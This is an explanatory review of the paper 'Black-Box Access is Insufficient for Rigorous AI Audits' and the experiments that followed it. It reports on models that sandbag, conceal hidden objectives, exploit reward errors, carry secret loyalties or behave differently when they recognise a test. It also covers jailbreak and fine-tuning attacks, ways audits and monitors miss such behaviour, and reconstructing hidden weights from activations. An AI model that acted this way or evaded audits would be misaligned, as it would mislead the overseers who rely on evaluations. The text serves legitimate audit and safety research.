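# "Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits": The Paper, Its Evidence and Its Influence

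## What does the paper claim, and why does it say that querying a model is not enough?

An AI audit is a structured evaluation of an AI system, or of the company that develops it, against stated criteria. An auditor might check whether a hiring tool scores men and women alike, or whether a chatbot will give out dangerous instructions. An auditor's findings depend partly on how much access the developer gives. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors cannot evaluate a system rigorously if they can only send it inputs and read its outputs. They asked for access to the system's internals and to information about how its developer built and deployed it.

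The paper has 21 authors. Stephen Casper of MIT and Carson Ezell of Harvard led the writing. Most of the others worked at universities in the United States, Canada and Britain, and a few at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, or at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. The paper appeared as a preprint in January 2024 and in its final form in June 2024, at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) in Rio de Janeiro.

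### Audits at the start of 2024

In January 2024 there were no widely adopted norms for AI audits. Developers mostly evaluated their own unreleased models and chose which methods and results to publish. Some also invited outsiders to evaluate their models. As far as the public knew, those outsiders could query the model and read a few documents such as model cards, which are short summaries of a model and its uses.

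The best-known cases were the tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude by a team at the Alignment Research Center that later became the independent group METR. OpenAI gave the team early versions of GPT-4 but did not let it train them further or test the version that was later released. OpenAI's own published account acknowledged that the team would need to do both before anyone could reliably judge the released model's risky capabilities. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), the team reported that the released GPT-4 completed a few tasks that the early version had not. METR rejects the word "audit" for this work. It describes the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations, done under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found and no formal expectation that the findings would affect a release.

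Governments were starting to rely on audits. New York City required bias audits of automated hiring tools, and a US executive order required some developers to share test results with the federal government. Calls for audits often didn't specify what access auditors should have. Casper and colleagues feared that the voluntary, query-only practice would become the standard, and they cited lobbying in that direction. In 2021 Google had told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as input/output auditing.

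### Levels of access

Black-box access lets an auditor design inputs, send them to the model and analyse the outputs, much as any chatbot user can. Grey-box access also lets the auditor see some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words.

White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its activations (the values it computes on a given input) and its gradients (how much a result would change if inputs or weights changed slightly). It also lets the auditor fine-tune the model, or train it further on a small set of examples. The authors coined two more terms. De facto white-box access lets an auditor run all these analyses indirectly, for instance on the developer's servers, without being able to copy the weights. Outside-the-box access covers information about development and deployment: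 code, training data, documentation, details of use and internal test results.

The following table condenses the authors' list of the tests that each level permits.

| Technique | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets, manual attacks, attacks transferred from another model, gradient-free attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
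| Attacks guided by output probabilities | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gradient-based and hybrid attacks | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks on internal activations; study of internal mechanisms | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Review of methods, data and source code; tests that complement the developer's own | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Copying the weights | No | No | No | Yes | No |

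An "attack" here is a deliberate attempt to make the system fail. The grey-box column covers an auditor who sees only output probabilities, but the definition also allows access to some activations, so some grey-box arrangements could permit more than the column shows. Outside-the-box access is separate from the other levels, so an auditor could have every document and still be unable to query the model. The two white-box columns differ only in the last row, and the paper's case for secure auditing depends on that difference.

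### What the thesis commits the authors to

The title is categorical, but most of the paper's conclusions are comparative. Casper and colleagues conclude that people need to know what access the auditors had and what methods they used to interpret an audit properly. They also say that white-box and outside-the-box access allow "substantially more scrutiny" than queries alone, and that auditors should get more access when closer scrutiny is wanted. In the closing paragraph they go further and call deeper access "necessary but not sufficient for rigor".

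The claim that white-box access is better for audits than black-box access is hard to deny, because a white-box auditor can still send queries. The open question is how much the extra access adds. The claim that rigorous audits require more than black-box access is bolder. It depends on what counts as rigorous, and the paper sets no threshold. If queries are enough to answer an audit's question, a query-only audit of that question could be rigorous.

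Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who runs the algorithmic auditing firm ORCAA, pressed this point in February 2024 in *Black box auditing is fine*, a reply to the paper on her blog, mathbabe. She called all five of the limitations of black-box access listed in the paper wrong, although in the detail of her reply she accepted three of them as true and denied that they matter to an auditor. She blamed the paper's faults on academics writing about work that mostly happens outside academia. That is not quite fair to the section she criticised, since the paper names three Apollo Research staff among its main contributors.

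Much of the disagreement comes from auditing for different purposes. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish retrospective audits, which evaluate how a system has behaved, from prospective ones, which take place before release or test conditions that have not yet arisen. O'Neil's audits check whether a deployed system has harmed people. Casper and colleagues also want to know, before anyone has used a general-purpose model, what it might do.

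### Understanding a model from its answers

The authors first argue that querying a model does not give evaluators an understanding that carries over to new inputs. An AI system can receive far too many inputs for anyone to try them all, so evaluators use rules of thumb to decide which ones are relevant. They then tend to miss failures that ordinary test sets do not reveal, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors, where a hidden trigger switches on bad behaviour.

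O'Neil answers that she doesn't use such rules of thumb. Her firm gets all the historical data it can and looks at how the system treated actual people. She thinks "understanding" is unattainable, even for the programmers.

This is a good answer for a system with one narrow job and a long record, but it does not defend black-box access as the paper defines it. Records of past decisions about real people have to come from the company, because nobody can obtain them by querying a model. In the paper's scheme, they are closest to deployment details, a form of outside-the-box access. A model that nobody has yet deployed has no such records. O'Neil (2023) had also written, in *Auditing as policy*, a memo submitted to an OECD committee, that her method works well for something like a hiring algorithm and less well for ChatGPT or Facebook's news feed, which are "not auditable, at least not comprehensively".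 For those, she advised picking specific harms to specific groups and checking them one at a time.

Evidence from small models supports her on the narrow case, even without historical records. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models to predict death or dependency in stroke patients from 25 clinical variables. They made 24 copies and planted one of three kinds of flaw in each, such as a reversed risk factor or a subgroup whose risk the model understated. The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, which had access only to the predictions and was not told about the planted flaws. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and a script written to detect the three kinds of flaw found all 24. Giving the auditor the weights of two unflawed networks barely improved its description of them, which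 accounted for 95.1% of the variation in their outputs, compared with 94.7% from queries.

Two things limit the lesson. First, the auditor also raised many false or overstated alarms, and 60% of the reports that a program could check failed the check fixed in advance. Second, the flaws were common enough that a modest number of queries would find them. The understated subgroups, for example, held between 6% and 13% of the patients used for training, whereas the failures that worry Casper and colleagues may turn up once in a million uses.

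### What a clean test can show

Rare failures can escape even a large number of queries, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that a model fails on a share *p* of its uses, and that an auditor sends *n* independent queries that are representative of real use. The chance that none of them produces a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 10,000 queries, that chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. An auditor who sees no failures in 10,000 queries can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

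At 100 million uses a day, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean about 30,000 failures a day. That is an upper limit, and as far as the test can show, the true number could be anything from zero up to that limit. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the auditor would need about 300 million answers without a failure. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves more generally that catching a failure of frequency ε with probability 1 − η takes at least ln(1/η)/ε random queries.

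This assumes that the queries are representative. The figure of 3 in 10,000 doesn't apply to someone searching for a jailbreak, because an adversary does not pick inputs at random. Ordinary use can also differ from the test. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested on few snowy roads and then sold to someone who drives in snow nearly every day. He considers models that misbehave only under a condition that has probability ε in testing and a larger probability δ in use. For the worst such model, an evaluator who draws *m* test inputs at random will misjudge the risk by at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ on average, where L is the extra harm under the condition, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the condition appears in one test input in 100,000 and in half of real uses, and L is 1, the expected error after 10,000 tests is still at least 0.11, when the true risk could be anywhere between 0 and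 0.5.

The theorem concerns models that could exist and does not show that any particular model behaves this way. It also does not isolate the value of seeing inside a model, because Srivastava lets the white-box evaluator, but not the black-box one, draw samples from real use. The black-box evaluator therefore also lacks the kind of record that O'Neil insists on having.

Casper and colleagues claim only that a finite number of queries cannot give guarantees "without additional assumptions". Some researchers make such assumptions. The method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) scores each test query by how likely it is to produce a bad behaviour, fits a line to the highest scores, and extends that line to the number of queries expected after release. A small test can then forecast a much larger deployment, but only if the extreme scores follow the assumed pattern.

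Whether queries are enough also depends on what the auditor wants to know. A model that completes a dangerous task certainly has the ability, so tests establish a lower bound on capability, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains. Queries do this well, and they can also estimate averages efficiently. The method in *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) needed about a tenth as many queries as plain sampling to measure gaps in how a language model treats different groups of people. Showing that no permitted input causes a failure is much harder. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), a study of models that leak secrets, treats finding a leak, bounding how often leaks occur and certifying a limit over every permitted prompt as separate questions. O'Neil's objection applies to measuring rates of harm in a known population,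 but not to searching for rare or deliberately provoked failures.

### Components, misleading results, explanations and repairs

The authors also object that an auditor who sees only the whole system cannot study its parts separately. Many chatbots have filters that screen inputs or outputs, and such an auditor cannot examine these filters apart from the model. O'Neil agrees but says this is not a flaw, because an audit should determine whether something is going wrong, and whoever fixes the problem should find out where it is.

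Her example is a commercial tool, associated with the company Optum, that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* recounts the findings of Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. The tool predicted future medical spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients had less access to care and so cost less than equally sick white patients, which made them less likely to be chosen. One can detect that disparity by comparing equally sick patients, without examining the tool's internals.

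O'Neil's objection holds as long as the parts of the system stay together. A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request may be safe only because of its filter. If the developer later changes the filter, or someone steals the weights and runs the model without it, the audit result no longer applies. When a model could be deployed in several ways, knowing which part makes the system safe helps to answer O'Neil's question of whether something will go wrong.

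The paper argues that querying a model can give misleading results because evaluators' choice of inputs shapes what they find. A system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning. A developer who knows the tests can also tune the outputs on those cases without fixing the flaw. O'Neil replies that an auditor need not care about the reasoning as long as the system *consistently* passes, and that a good audit uses a battery of tests.

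A case from Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) supports O'Neil's view. Some of the company's models had scored 0, meaning no bias, on a test of social bias. A colleague asked whether anyone had checked that the models were answering the questions at all, and they were not. Both the misleading score and its correction came from looking at the models' outputs. Real records also make it harder to tune a system to the test, since the company would have had to treat real people well. But past consistency supports a forecast only while the system and its users stay much the same, and tests of an unreleased model have no real records to draw on. O'Neil does not treat audits as proof of safety either. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and O'Neil (2026) discussed where auditing risks creating a false sense of security, a danger that Casper and colleagues also raise.

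The two sides agree about explanations more than their tone suggests. The paper reports that black-box methods often misidentify which features of an input caused a decision, and that language models' accounts of their own reasoning tend to be unfaithful. O'Neil accepts this and goes further, arguing that explanations of algorithms are "almost always nonsense", so auditors should measure harm. Her scepticism applies to white-box explanations too, and Casper and colleagues concede in an appendix that a detailed understanding of the mechanisms inside leading models is not yet possible. The flaws in black-box explanations therefore don't show that white-box explanations are reliable. But auditors cannot always ignore explanations. In the European Union, people harmed by an automated decision may have a right to one, and a rejected applicant cannot learn from average outcomes why the system rejected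 her.

Finally, the authors argue that black-box tests give little guidance on fixing a fault beyond training the model on the examples that went wrong, which may leave the cause untouched. O'Neil answers that auditors should not repair anything, because someone paid to fix problems has a reason to find problems, or to find only the fixable ones. The point about independence is sound, and the authors also worry about conflicts of interest. But they include help with fixes among the purposes of an audit, and an auditor can identify a cause without being paid to remove it. Knowing that the health-care tool was designed to predict spending, for example, pointed to the remedy. According to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, correcting this would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

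Cen and Alur offer a way to decide such disputes case by case. They treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor specifies the claim being tested, who bears the burden of proof and how much error is tolerable, then works out what evidence the test requires. They would give every auditor at least black-box access, because it is cheap and the results clearly reflect the system's own behaviour. They would add more access where the claim calls for it, since queries cannot show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. They also think full access to the whole training process is often unnecessary.

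## What does access to a model's internals add, and have later experiments borne this out?

Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of test that need access to a model's internals. An auditor can use gradients to search for failures, study what the model's activations represent, or fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that its developer tried to remove. They argue that these tests find more problems even in a model that the public will only query. In later comparisons of auditors with different levels of access, the benefit of deeper access depended heavily on what the auditor wanted to know.

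### Searching for failures with gradients

An auditor who can only query a model searches for failures by trial and error. Gradients make the search more efficient by showing how to adjust the whole input at once to bring the model closer to failure. This works best for images, since a pixel can be made slightly brighter or darker. Words can't be changed by small amounts in this way, so gradient methods for language models rely on approximations.

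Many query-only attacks use gradients indirectly. Some estimate them from a large number of queries. In others, the attacker develops the attack on an open model, whose gradients anyone can compute, and then tries it on the closed one. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this second way. "Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" cites this as evidence that gradients are valuable. It is, but it also means that an auditor can get part of the benefit without access to the closed model's internals. The paper also acknowledges that some query-only methods, including prompts written by people, compete well on language models. A better argument for using both gradient and query-only methods is that they find different failures. Gradient methods often produce strings of apparent gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to try.

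The auditor can also search for a small change that causes bad behaviour when made to the activations instead of the input. Activations vary continuously, so gradients work on them without approximation, and a hidden trigger may be easier to find there than among all possible sentences. If no change up to a certain size causes a failure, no input that shifts the activations by less than that can cause one either. But a search can miss harmful changes, so finding none doesn't prove that none exist. The search can also raise false alarms, because some altered activations may not correspond to any input a user could type.

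### The sycophancy example

Interpretability is the study of a model's inner workings. The paper's main example of it concerns sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its user's views. An auditor might want to know whether a chatbot answers conservatives and liberals differently. The auditor can query the chatbot as users with different stated politics and compare the answers, but the chatbot might still pander on questions that nobody tried. The paper proposes training a classifier to tell from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can, the paper argues, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot will not pander in this way.

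The reasoning is sound in its ideal form. Let *P* be the user's politics, *H* the activations from which the model computes its answer, and *Y* the answer. If *P* can affect *Y* only through *H*, then I(*P*; *Y*) ≤ I(*P*; *H*) by the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, where I measures how much information one quantity contains about another. So if the activations contain no information about the user's politics, neither do the answers.

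But an auditor never observes I(*P*; *H*), only that one particular classifier failed after training on a limited number of examples. Another classifier might have succeeded. The test also has to cover everything the answer depends on, and a language model can draw on its activations for every earlier word in the conversation. If the user wrote "I'm a conservative", the activations for those words will almost certainly differ from those for "I'm a liberal", so the reassuring result would be rare in the case the authors chose.

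Even when a classifier detects the user's politics in a model's activations, that information may not affect the model's answer. To find out, the auditor has to change the representation and see whether the answer changes. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes an audit that does this with steering vectors, which are sets of numbers added to the activations to strengthen or weaken a concept. The method often revealed substantial bias where a standard input-output test showed little. A different query-based test then confirmed the bias, which makes the result more credible but also means that better queries could have exposed the bias.

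### Fine-tuning to reveal suppressed abilities

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and sometimes try to make them "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Such training may hide an ability without removing it, and a little fine-tuning can bring it back. This matters most when outsiders can fine-tune the model, because the developer has published the weights or sells fine-tuning as a service, or because someone has stolen the weights. Fine-tuning is less obviously useful for assessing a model that people can only query.

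Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested what access to a model's internals adds in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. Two of the original paper's authors took part, so the study is not an independent check. The team used eight unlearning methods to suppress potentially dangerous biology knowledge in a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which gave them 65 versions to examine. They tried five attacks that change only the input and six that tamper with the weights or activations. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute then contributed another input attack, which it kept secret from most of the team. Fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 versions.

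The original model answered 70% of the questions in a multiple-choice biology test correctly. After the most successful unlearning method was applied, it scored 26%, close to guessing. The best input attack raised the score to only 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. An auditor who had tried only prompts would have thought that the knowledge was almost gone.

The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps, so most of the gain is unlikely to come from teaching the model new biology. But the knowledge may be present and still out of reach for anyone who can only write prompts. The 66% figure is therefore a realistic measure of the risk for a model with public weights, but a cautious estimate for a query-only model. A regulator who treated it as the actual risk of a query-only model might block one that no user could misuse. Che and colleagues also found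 that tampering results modestly improve predictions of how well the worst input attack will do. With four predictors, adding tampering results raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83. All the models in the study derive from Llama-3-8B, so larger ones may behave differently.

### How much access is worth in three audit tasks

Deeper access is one of several things that can improve an audit, and a developer might offer an auditor more queries instead. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured these trade-offs using probes as stand-ins for auditors. A probe is a small neural network trained to read a property from a model's outputs or activations. They varied how much of the model the probe could access, how many queries it had to learn from, and how large it was, which was their measure of compute. Access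 ranged from the output alone, to the scores or probabilities behind it, to the hidden layers, which are the stages of computation between input and output.

One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Data and compute mattered more than access for this task. With reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is unsurprising, because the gap is defined by the model's outputs. It also fits O'Neil's view that auditors can measure harm without looking inside the model.

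In another task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input, and the probe had to detect these swaps. The researchers measured success by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen manipulated response higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes that saw only the output stayed at 0.50 however many queries they had. On average, access to the score behind the model's prediction added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the hidden layer nearest the input added another 0.05.

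The output-only probes were almost certain to fail at this task, because the classifier answered only yes or no and the researchers chose substitute inputs that would be hard to detect. A real auditor might send the same queries anonymously as a customer and compare the answers. An auditor with the weights could check the answer by running the model on the query, without a probe, provided that the developer had handed over the right model. The dishonest developer in the experiment also supplied genuine activations from the substitute input. Invented activations might have been harder to detect.

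The third task was to tell lies from honest replies in four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with that one layer and 100 transcripts reached 0.92, while a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers reached 0.90. A probe with both the layer and 3,000 transcripts reached 0.98. The benefit of hidden layers varied between models. Probes using only the reply text reached 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, where further layers also kept helping.

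These figures overstate how well the probes detect deception in general, because they come from the same kind of lie that the probes were trained on. In that setting, the model was instructed to deceive, and the instruction was hidden from the probe. The activations may still carry traces of the instruction, so a probe could score well partly by detecting those. When Goyal and colleagues tested full-access probes on new kinds of lie, such as falsely denying knowledge to a user with harmful intentions, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind it was close to chance on two models, and more access made the results worse. An auditor looking for a new kind of deception would face much the same problem.

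Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, which found that white-box deception probes had only a weak advantage over black-box ones. Both studies concern reading activations, one part of what the original paper means by white-box access. The three-task study did not test access to weights or training data, and two of its tasks used very small classifiers with five input features.

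### Finding a flaw that nobody has described

In those tasks the auditor knew what to look for. Researchers study the harder case with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another team tries to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known game. The model had learned to exploit errors in how its training rewarded it, and to conceal this. Of the four teams that investigated, the three with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it.

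This result supports the paper's overall case for more than query access, but not for white-box access in particular. The winning teams had both the weights and the training data, and the paper counts training data as outside-the-box access. Separating the two effects would require one team with the weights but no data, and another with the data but only query access to the model. A single team's failure is also weak evidence of how often query-only auditors would fail.

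A much larger comparison favoured black-box tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool was a black-box one that used a second model to write varied openings for the audited model to continue. It raised the rate to 58.0%.

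The five white-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often failed to turn a useful clue into the right guess. In one case, an interpretability tool pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent still missed that the model was cheating on programming tests. A more capable agent or an experienced person might have used the same evidence better.

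The study also used "black-box" broadly. Its best tools let the agent start the model's reply for it, make it write the user's side of the conversation, or drop the chat format altogether, none of which an ordinary chat window allows. The white-box tools read or altered activations, and the study did not test gradient-based attacks or fine-tuning. So it shows that well-designed queries can beat today's interpretability tools, but it doesn't show that white-box access as a whole adds nothing.

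Queries did much worse against a narrower flaw. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports tests on models that secretly served a particular party under certain conditions. Auditors who did not know whom the model served never detected the loyalty with any of five query techniques, even when they knew what conditions activated it. When they knew whom it served, they could elicit the behaviour, but some unaltered models also gave answers that looked loyal. The tests did not include white-box tools, so they do not show whether such tools would work better.

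White-box tools had mixed results against sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave an auditing team five models and 160 person-hours. Two of the models deliberately did badly on some tests, and the other three were honest but had odd habits meant to confuse the auditors. Using transcripts, prompts and probes, the team caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three honest models. The probes were more effective than the query-based methods, but they also responded to harmless habits such as double negatives.

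The team then got 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct worked example restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Fine-tuning was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at proving it. Removing it may be enough for an auditor who wants to know how capable a model is. But Taylor and colleagues warn that sandbagging may be easier to remove from their artificial sandbaggers than from a model that hides its abilities of its own accord.

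### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. It strengthens the case against output-only tests because running more of them does not solve the problem. In Srivastava's formula for the error of a black-box evaluator, (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ, ε can be read as the chance that the model mistakes a test input for real use. If the model recognises every test, ε is zero, and the evaluator's expected error on the worst such model is at least δL/4, however large the number of tests, *m*.

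Some evidence suggests that real models behave differently when they suspect a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed remarks about being tested, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo has a stake in the argument, since it evaluates models for developers and would use the access it is asking for. An ordinary user cannot edit a model's reasoning, but doing so does not require the weights or activations, so the experiment supports the case for more than black-box access but not for full white-box access.

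Queries can reveal some of the effect of a model knowing that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a test environment that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative. It measures how a model behaves when told about the test, but an auditor also needs to know how the model behaves when it works this out without mentioning it.

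Activations can help with that. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model mentioned being tested in 0.8% of cases, while analysis of its internals pointed to unspoken awareness in 6.5%. A model's written reasoning may also become a less useful guide. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let overseers catch misbehaving AI agents, often by reading their actions and reasoning, are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. These findings concern monitoring more than audits, but an auditor who depends on written reasoning has the same problem.

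Detecting that a model is aware of being tested does not show how much that awareness changed the result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's white-box analysis of its Mythos 5.2 model, which in 43% of audit transcripts linked an internal sense of being tested to a choice the model made. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

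To check whether a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, an auditor could suppress the model's internal signs of that awareness and run the test again. When Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. But changing activations can also create behaviour that would not otherwise occur. In the AuditBench experiments, steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they did not have, and the auditing agent's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. An auditor who sees more misbehaviour after suppressing awareness therefore has to check whether the intervention revealed it or caused it.

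## What else should auditors see, and how could access be kept secure?

An auditor could have all of a model's weights and still not know what data it learned from, which tests its developer had already run, or who uses it. Casper and colleagues therefore also want auditors to have outside-the-box access. They expect it to help auditors design tests, decide where to look for faults, and trace faults to their source.

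### What each kind of information is for

Seeing the developer's code and settings for fine-tuning a large model would save auditors work, since the developer may have spent weeks or months getting them right. An auditor who starts from scratch will probably fine-tune the model less well, so that auditor's failure to bring out a hidden ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

Knowing the developer's methods helps an auditor guess what might be wrong with a model. Developers often train models on people's judgements, for example, and if those people weren't representative, the model may have picked up their biases. When a developer has tried to fix a flaw, an auditor can judge the fix better with the training examples used for it and the model's weights from before and after. Internal test results show what the developer has already covered, so the auditor can look elsewhere. This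 only works if the developer reports the results honestly, since it could steer an auditor away from a problem by claiming to have tested for it.

Training data can contain problems that nobody would find by querying the model. The paper cites work by Abeba Birhane and colleagues and by David Thiel, who found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked in widely used training datasets. Those datasets were public, but the researchers would have needed a developer's permission to examine closed ones. Access to the data also lets auditors check whether someone has planted examples to corrupt the model, and whether the developer used copyrighted work lawfully.

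The data can also change what a test result means. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams in code. The drawing looks less impressive once you know that people have posted many TikZ animals online, and that GPT-4 may have trained on them. Limited access to the data may be enough to answer a narrow question. For example, a tool that reports whether a dataset contains a particular text could help settle a copyright complaint, but it would not uncover harmful material that nobody thought to search for.

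Auditors also need to know which version of the model they are testing, because a developer could submit one version and release another. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about how the model works. Auditors would still have to trust the developer to label versions honestly, though the researchers hope cryptography could eventually make that trust unnecessary.

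### Help from the developer's staff

The authors treat technical assistance as another form of outside-the-box access. A developer can provide computing power, help with fine-tuning, suggest realistic test cases, or connect the model to the tools that customers would use. After METR tested one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about METR's approach. Anthropic explained that getting a model to perform near the limits of its abilities is difficult research, and that most of the expertise is inside AI companies.

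Without such help, an auditor may underestimate a dangerous ability. But the developer usually benefits from a reassuring result, so it has a reason to help badly or selectively. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that arbitrary influence by developers would undermine an audit's independence, and they leave it to others to work out how the law should handle this. They suggest only that developers answer auditors' specific requests in good faith. The auditor would then choose the questions, but might still be unable to tell whether the answers are any good. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give auditors more access and information and let them work alone, even if the auditors sometimes rediscover what the developer already knows.

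### Three kinds of safeguard

Developers worry that auditors could leak their models or trade secrets, and misuse of a leaked model could also harm the public. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards that they say would let auditors do white-box and outside-the-box work without the weights leaving the developer's servers.

The technical safeguard is an interface through which auditors run white-box tests remotely. An early, narrow example was OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5, in which customers supplied training examples and OpenAI adjusted the weights without showing them. Another proposal gives auditors full access to a mock model and mock data, where they write and debug tests before submitting them to run on the real model and data. This works better for tests planned in advance than for exploration, because the mock model won't have the real one's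 peculiarities and auditors must make another submission each time they want to follow up on a result.

Hiding all the weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to stop an auditor from reconstructing the model. A small subset of the weights is unlikely to be of much use to a thief, and an auditor who records enough activations can calculate weights that are hidden. Suppose that one layer of a network multiplies a list of incoming activations *h* by a grid of weights *W* to produce a list of results *z*, so that *z* = *Wh*. If *h* has 5,000 entries, the auditor can find *W* by recording *h* and *z* for 5,000 inputs with linearly independent activations. Putting the lists side by side as columns gives *Z* = *WH*, and so *W* = *ZH*⁻¹. Rounding or added noise would make the answer less exact.

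Bucknall and colleagues note that even with grey-box access, an attacker can use a model's output probabilities to infer details of its design, such as the width of its hidden layers. They think contracts could manage this risk, and that software might one day detect the systematic queries such attacks require.

De facto white-box access is therefore more of a goal than an existing technique. By definition it lets auditors run any analysis they like, which could include printing the weights. Developers have to restrict the output to prevent this, and each restriction may block a legitimate test. The paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure at once. Narrower interfaces look easier to secure. In the deception experiment by Goyal and colleagues, a single hidden layer gave nearly all of the benefit. An interface that released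 only that layer's activations, with the reply as plain text, would expose far less than one that released every layer.

The physical safeguard is a secure room at the developer's premises, where auditors can work with the full model. This is more flexible than a remote interface and makes copying harder. The authors compare it with inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. These inspections show that outsiders can inspect very sensitive sites on a large scale, but the inspectors work under agreements that states have signed, while the auditors of leading AI models came at the developer's invitation. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, called on-site work the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". Embedded evaluators, who work inside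 a developer with access like an employee's, are a later version of the idea.

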